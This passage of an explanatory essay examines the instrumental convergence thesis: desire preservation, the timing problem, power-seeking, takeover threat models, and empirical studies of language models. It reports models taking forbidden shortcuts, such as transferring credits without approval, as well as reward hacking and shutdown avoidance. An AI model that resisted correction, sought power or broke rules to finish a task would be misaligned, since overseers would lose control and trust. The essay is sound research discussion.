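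The size of the change matters too. Suppose the agent cares only about prizes, and its old and new values for each prize have a correlation of 0.9. It then ranks a given pair of prizes the same way under both sets of desires about 86 per cent of the time, so if it faces only one such choice, it usually loses nothing by changing. If it faces ten choices, between unrelated pairs of prizes, there is a 79 per cent chance that it would choose differently at least once under the new desires. So even a slight change is usually worth avoiding if avoiding it takes no effort and the agent has many choices left to make.

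### Two buttons

Some writers make a stronger claim than Gallow's. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents the argument that a system aiming only to maximise its utility function will never take an act that it foresees will alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the function it has now.

In Gallow's counterexample, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and its only goal at present is to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing either button makes its only goal to push the other one as many times as possible. Gallow concludes that the agent can best achieve its current goal by changing it.

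Whether he is right depends on how many turns the agent has. With two turns remaining, an agent can push the button it wants only once, because doing so makes it want the other, so each button gets one push. With three turns, an agent that wants to push left can do so on the first turn and will push left again during the last two. If it pushes right first, it keeps its goal but pushes left only once. An agent that protected its goal on every turn would push right three times and never push left.

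With four turns, the two first acts are equally good. Pushing left gives the agent one left push now, but with its goal changed, it will then make one fewer left push in the remaining three turns than it would have with its present goal. So Gallow's verdict holds only if the number of turns is odd or the agent slightly prefers to push the button sooner.

In general, an agent should change its desires when, judged by its present desires, it gains more from the change than it loses by making its later choices with different desires. With three turns, the agent gains one push and loses nothing later, but with four it also loses one push.

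*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same test to a machine that wants to maximise paperclip production and wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. The machine asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, which is normally the one it already has. But suppose a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy the machine if it refuses and make a thousand paperclips if it obeys. The machine should then adopt the new goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

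### The timing problem

All of this assumes that an agent should judge a change of desires by the desires it has before the change. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality in terms of adopting suitable means to one's ends.

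In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. The convergence thesis relies on means-rationality alone, because it is supposed to apply whatever an agent's ends are.
2. An agent violates means-rationality only by failing to take a required means to a goal it has.
3. While an agent still has a goal that it is going to abandon, it has not yet failed to achieve it.
4. Once it has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer its own, and means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means.
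5. So an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality at any time.

The conclusion is about what rationality permits. In online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. But if keeping a goal and abandoning it are both rational, we can't infer from an agent's rationality that it will keep its goal.

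A common account of means-end coherence gives the argument some support. On this account, the *wide-scope* interpretation, it is irrational to have an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend the means, all at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out: intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief. An agent that drops its end therefore satisfies the requirement. The encyclopedia also reports the objection that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

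### The moment of decision

In one of the paper's examples, as a reader simplified it online, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops.

According to the argument, Marian is never irrational. The reader replied that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she wants the wall to be blue, and pressing the button is a necessary means to that. The wide-scope requirement seems to support the reader. On the first day Marian still has her goal, believes that pressing the button is necessary and doesn't intend to press it, and the requirement forbids that combination. She would satisfy the requirement if she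 dropped her goal at once, but she keeps it until the night.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. On their view, an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes, because it will never have failed at a goal while holding it. The reader answered that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it ever fails at a goal it still has.

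The reason given for the exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her children to inherit her house and knows that they won't unless she makes a will, but dies without making one. The failure comes after her death, when she no longer has any goals, yet she neglected a necessary means to something she wanted. If she was irrational, an agent can be at fault for a failure that comes when the goal is gone. Southan and colleagues could say that the exception covers only abandoning a goal, which she didn't do, but they would then need another reason for the exception.

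Other work on instrumental rationality questions the timing. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero argues that a person can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before taking any action towards fulfilling it. If so, an agent could be irrational before the second day. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. On that view, the agent could be irrational over the two days as a whole even if step 5 is true. But Tenenbaum's idea concerns how people pursue ends over time, and it isn't obvious that it covers an end the agent gives up halfway.

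### Which desires judge the future

Several readers objected that the argument applies only to very short-sighted agents. For example, an agent might make ten paperclips a day and have ten days left. After the first day, it can switch to wanting cakes and make ten of those a day instead. If it judges all ten days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it has that day, both are worth 100. One reader pointed out that an agent that judges the second way would want to give itself extremely easy goals, such as there being sand on beaches.

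Southan rejected both descriptions. The agent in the paper can look as far ahead as it likes, but it can also foresee that it will no longer have its old goal, and so regard the missing paperclips as irrelevant. Southan said that abandoning the goal need not satisfy the agent, and simply doesn't dissatisfy it. An agent that counts failures this way finds none whether it keeps the goal or drops it.

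The two sides therefore disagree about whether what happens after an agent loses a goal can be a reason for it not to lose that goal. The critics think it can, because the agent still has the goal when it decides, and the goal is for the wall to be blue or for there to be paperclips. Some added that a "goal" is hardly a goal if its future failure doesn't matter to the agent. Southan answered that a goal is any end an agent intends to bring about for its own sake, and that we shouldn't assume a superintelligent agent would care about its goals as people do.

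The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *Instrumental Rationality* that having a goal does not in itself provide a reason. If Raz is right, merely having a goal gives an agent no reason to keep it, but also no reason to buy paint. His view therefore doesn't help Southan and colleagues as it might seem to, because it doesn't single out keeping the goal as the one means an agent may neglect.

Gallow's result depends on only a limited form of the critics' premise. His agent maximises expected utility at the first stage, and its desire function at that stage assigns a value to every complete world, including what happens after its desires change. If it values keeping its desires and getting b more than changing them and getting a, changing them is irrational by the standard of expected utility. This judgement is about the agent's choice at the first stage, so it doesn't depend on whether the changed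 agent later does anything wrong. Someone who thinks instrumental rationality is only means-end coherence can reject this standard, but Gallow's probabilities still hold for agents that meet it.

His model also has room for the attitude Southan describes. Some people want pizza tomorrow only if they still feel like it then, while most people who want a forest to survive want that even if they stop caring about forests. Both kinds of desire are possible in a grand-world decision. An agent with the first kind might value changing its desires and getting a exactly as much as keeping them and getting b, and so be indifferent between the two. When the three values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, an exact tie has probability zero, and the chance that the agent keeps its desires remains 2/3. Anyone who expects indifference to be common has to argue that agents tend to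 have desires of the first kind.

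## What the sequential results imply for the convergence thesis

Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's five convergent means. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The results about capability and available sets give those four more support, but only in some situations or for some kinds of desire.

| Means | Random desires tend to favour it when | They may not favour it when |
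|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Death would remove choices the agent would otherwise have | The agent must risk death to get further choices, as in Russian roulette |
| Desire preservation | The agent will make its later choices by whatever desires it then has | The agent can bind itself, or changing its desires serves the ones it has now |
| Cognitive enhancement | The agent gains better choices and can still do everything it could before | The agent dislikes the change, or can't predict what its improved self will do |
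| Better technology | The agent wants outcomes it can't yet reach | Its best outcomes are close by, and new tools would replace abilities it needs |
| Resources | They improve the agent's chances at almost anything, and getting them is fairly safe | The attempt is risky, or the agent cares about whatever it would take them from |

Gallow calls the convergence thesis mostly false because, for most items on the list, there are decisions, such as those in the right-hand column, in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. But Bostrom claimed only that these means are useful in a wide range of situations, and a few exceptions can't refute that. Desire preservation also has exceptions, such as the agent with two buttons, yet Gallow accepts that random desires favour it in a great many decisions.

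The favourable cases can't confirm the thesis either, because nobody knows how often agents will face each kind of decision. Gallow knows of a natural way to assign probabilities to desires, but not to decisions. Tarsney's theorems avoid this problem only for pairs of positions that his rankings cover. The case for survival and general-purpose resources is probably stronger than Gallow allows, since an agent that is dead or has no resources can usually bring about much less. The case for technology and cognitive enhancement depends more on what the agent wants.

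### Favoured, likely and catastrophic

An agent may be unlikely to choose an act even if random desires favour it. If the agent has a 12 per cent chance of choosing one of ten available acts, that act is convergent by Gallow's modest definition, but the agent will probably do something else. Gallow applies this to human extinction. Even if a random agent were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might not be at all likely to do either.

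The more-choices bias can make a first act likely, as it does for waiting in Take or Wait, but an observer can't tell what the agent will do afterwards. An agent might gather energy to calculate pi, build a city or drive people off their land.

Gallow doubts the argument that getting rid of people would open more choices because people could otherwise destroy the agent. Other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without humans might contain very few choices. The bias can also favour acts that endanger the agent, as in Russian roulette, so it need not favour removing every threat to the agent's future.

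The first doubt depends on counting how many times an agent has to choose. An agent that must answer forty objections before it can build a bridge makes more choices than one that can build it right away, but it may be able to bring about fewer outcomes. If we compare available sets instead, people who can block an agent's plans may leave it with fewer options, even though they give it more decisions to make. People also make some outcomes possible, such as trade and conversation, so removing them could shrink the available set.

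Human extinction is also hard to undo. An agent strong enough to kill everyone whenever it likes can leave people alone today and still kill them later, but after killing them it might never be able to reach an outcome that includes them. For such an agent, the more-choices bias favours leaving people alive for now. It favours acting against them early only if waiting would endanger the agent's later choices.

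Gallow considers a similar argument from desire preservation. An agent may resist being shut down if people plan to change its desires, and as long as people exist, they could try again. He replies that those people may also help satisfy the agent's desires, depending on what it wants, and that other biases may outweigh this one in a complicated decision.

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often run together:

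- *Goal Realization*: things like power would increase an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit correspond to Gallow's distinction between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is much stronger than either. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money, but very few people seek control over everyone else. He thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

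The theorems about shutdown don't establish the stronger claim. An agent that stays on can better achieve its goals, but Thorstad points out that those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also argues that shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument. It would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try.

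An agent that disempowers people must either care very little about doing so or care much more about something else. Thorstad calls these *catastrophic underweighting* and *rapid swamping*. Slight misalignment isn't enough for either. For example, an agent that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

If an agent's desires are random, catastrophic underweighting is normal, because the agent is as likely to prefer a world without people as a world with them. Anyone who assumes random desires therefore already accepts much of what Thorstad disputes. The remaining question is whether such an agent would think it worthwhile to try to gain enough power to disempower humanity.

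### Absolute power

Tarsney argues that it often would if the agent had a good chance of success. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better for it than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Absolute power would also meet Thorstad's condition about degree, since people couldn't prevent any outcome the agent chose.

Tarsney allows that an agent may decline to seek such power if the attempt would require too great a sacrifice, or if its prospects are already very good. He also thinks the argument predicts much less in a world like ours, with many powerful agents. There, even the most powerful agents can't hope for absolute power, and pursuing power usually brings great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

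A small model shows how much the alternative to seeking absolute power matters. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An attempt at absolute power succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the agent with its worst outcome. Success is worth almost 1 and failure almost 0, so the attempt is worth about p. If the agent makes no attempt, it can choose any of k outcomes. It therefore makes the attempt only if all k are worth less than p, which has probability pᵏ.

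| Chance of success | Agent can already secure one outcome | Agent can already pick from three | Agent can already pick from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that already has ten outcomes to choose from almost never gambles when the odds are even, but usually gambles when success is nearly certain. Rivals would make the gamble less attractive by lowering the chance of success.

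These figures depend on how desires are distributed. With a thousand outcomes whose values are normally distributed, the 35 per cent in the table becomes about 94 per cent, because the best of a thousand then tends to be far better than the best of ten. They also depend on how bad failure is. If failure led to an outcome with an ordinary random value, an agent with one secure outcome would make the attempt 55 per cent of the time, even with only a 10 per cent chance of success.

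Tarsney remarks that precise probabilities may not matter much for judging the danger, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a risk deserves attention only if it is more likely than not. But the reply works only if the 50 per cent is the chance of seeking power on a catastrophic scale. Tarsney's theorems about strict convergence imply only that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the stronger of two positions, which may be only slightly stronger than the other.

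### Aversion to power and conflicts over it

Tarsney leaves open whether agents might dislike power-seeking in itself. A random agent is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. That symmetry is less plausible for a trained agent, because developers who fear power-seeking would try to instil the aversion and would have no reason to instil the attraction.

A trained aversion also has to outweigh what the agent would gain by acting against it. If an agent could have absolute power, worth 1, for certain and its alternative is worth 0.7, it would gain 0.3 by taking power, so an aversion of 0.2 wouldn't stop it but one of 0.4 would. An aversion that works while an agent has little to gain may therefore fail when it has more to gain.

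Tarsney also asks when one agent's power reduces another's. On his definition, it doesn't have to. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with any toppings one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can be sure of getting olives only if the others can't prevent it.

A random agent would probably disagree with people about the best outcome. If there are a hundred outcomes and its desires are independent of ours, its favourite matches ours 1 per cent of the time. But disagreement doesn't always lead to conflict. If people care about Earth and the agent cares about distant asteroids, both could get most of what they want, unless the agent could use Earth's resources on the asteroids. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model that exception. Tarsney leaves the general conditions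 under which disempowering others is a convergent means for later work.

### Desires shaped by training

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that desires are random, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Tarsney allows that such systems might predictably be disinclined to seek power, or have values close enough to ours for their power to be harmless. He studies default tendencies because developers may find it hard to be very confident, before deploying a new agent, that training has removed them. This reason depends on alignment being difficult, which Tarsney says is unclear.

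Thorstad thinks the familiar examples of training going wrong don't show that it will go catastrophically wrong. One agent earned rewards when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge to understand that such behaviour misses the point. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

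The exchange shows that the model could recognise the problem with a badly stated goal. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do when given tools and a task to finish, because a model can recognise a rule without following it.

Training could also strengthen the tendency. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), seeking power often leads to outcomes that training rewards, so negative feedback on the power-seeking people notice might encourage power-seeking that is harder to notice. In the earlier shutdown example, the odds against shutdown were n to k, where k measured how far training favoured goals that lead to shutdown. Thorstad's argument gives reason to expect a large k, but training that rewarded the results of staying on could make k less than 1.

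Who has to provide the missing evidence depends on the claim. Bostrom claimed only to see the beginnings of an argument for fearing that creating a superintelligence would lead to existential catastrophe by default. Anyone who asserts outright that it would needs a reason to expect the superintelligence to have desires that lead to catastrophe, and Gallow and Thorstad are right that the convergence results don't provide one. Thorstad adds that the argument should be strong enough to justify the attention governments and donors now give to this risk.

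But a developer who claims that a new agent is safe is also making a claim about what it wants. Thorstad mostly objects to arguments that catastrophe is likely, and refuting them doesn't show that its probability is low. Tarsney's more modest conclusion, that we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment, can hold even if all of Thorstad's objections are right, as long as alignment is at least somewhat difficult.

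### Evidence from trained models

Gallow ends by calling for careful empirical work on what, if anything, future AI systems will desire. Experiments so far measure behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about desires. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, for example, the model could take credits from another team without the required approval.

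The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran each model three times on every version, for 1,680 runs in total. They judged the outcome mainly from the final state of the computer system rather than from the model's explanations. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rates in five of the versions show what affected how often the models took it.

| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
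|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 of 210 |
| The same, but the instructions call success critical | 4 of 210 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the shortcut helps, which is good evidence that the models responded to its usefulness. They also show that 18 of the 86 cases involved no rule-breaking. When the official procedure was blocked, the models still didn't take the shortcut in 82 per cent of runs. Some may not have found it, but others gave up the task rather than break the rule. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished, while GLM-5.1 transferred the credits. An agent that wanted only to complete the task would have had no reason to avoid the shortcut.

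The results also varied with the model and the instructions. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18.

One finding bears on Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. The researchers reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the model took a shortcut to complete the task. In 69 of those, it had opened the relevant policy, or another document stating the limits, before it acted. Access to the rule did not prevent the shortcut in these cases, though the researchers didn't test whether the model had understood what it read.

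The experiment supports the claim that models sometimes take a means because it is useful, which is weaker than the convergence thesis. Testing the thesis would require giving agents many different final goals and the same opportunity to gain resources or stay in operation, then seeing whether their choices converged. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead paired each task with its own shortcut. The tasks were also short and had no lasting consequences, so the models had little reason to build up resources or keep options open for later.

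*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines how training changes such tendencies. It tested 16 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model, taken at different points in its later training. Each snapshot was given the same 76 test items about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. A second language model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of that kind.

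The rate was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and it rose to 38.2 per cent after training on which of two answers people prefer. The next stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The rate peaked at 46.1 per cent early in this stage and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. More than half of the rise to the peak happened before the reinforcement learning began.

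Between the first and last snapshots, 13 items stopped showing such reasoning and 3 started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The exact rates are less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of items for the final snapshot but on only 55 per cent at the peak.

These results count against the view that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. They also illustrate why a random draw may be a poor guide to a trained system, since the same model gave very different answers at different stages. But Alparslan and colleagues studied only one family of models, and the models were rewarded for solving self-contained problems rather than for achieving long-term goals in the world. They also measured only what the model wrote. A model could write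 less about gaining resources or avoiding shutdown and still do both when it had the tools, or it could write about them often and never do either.
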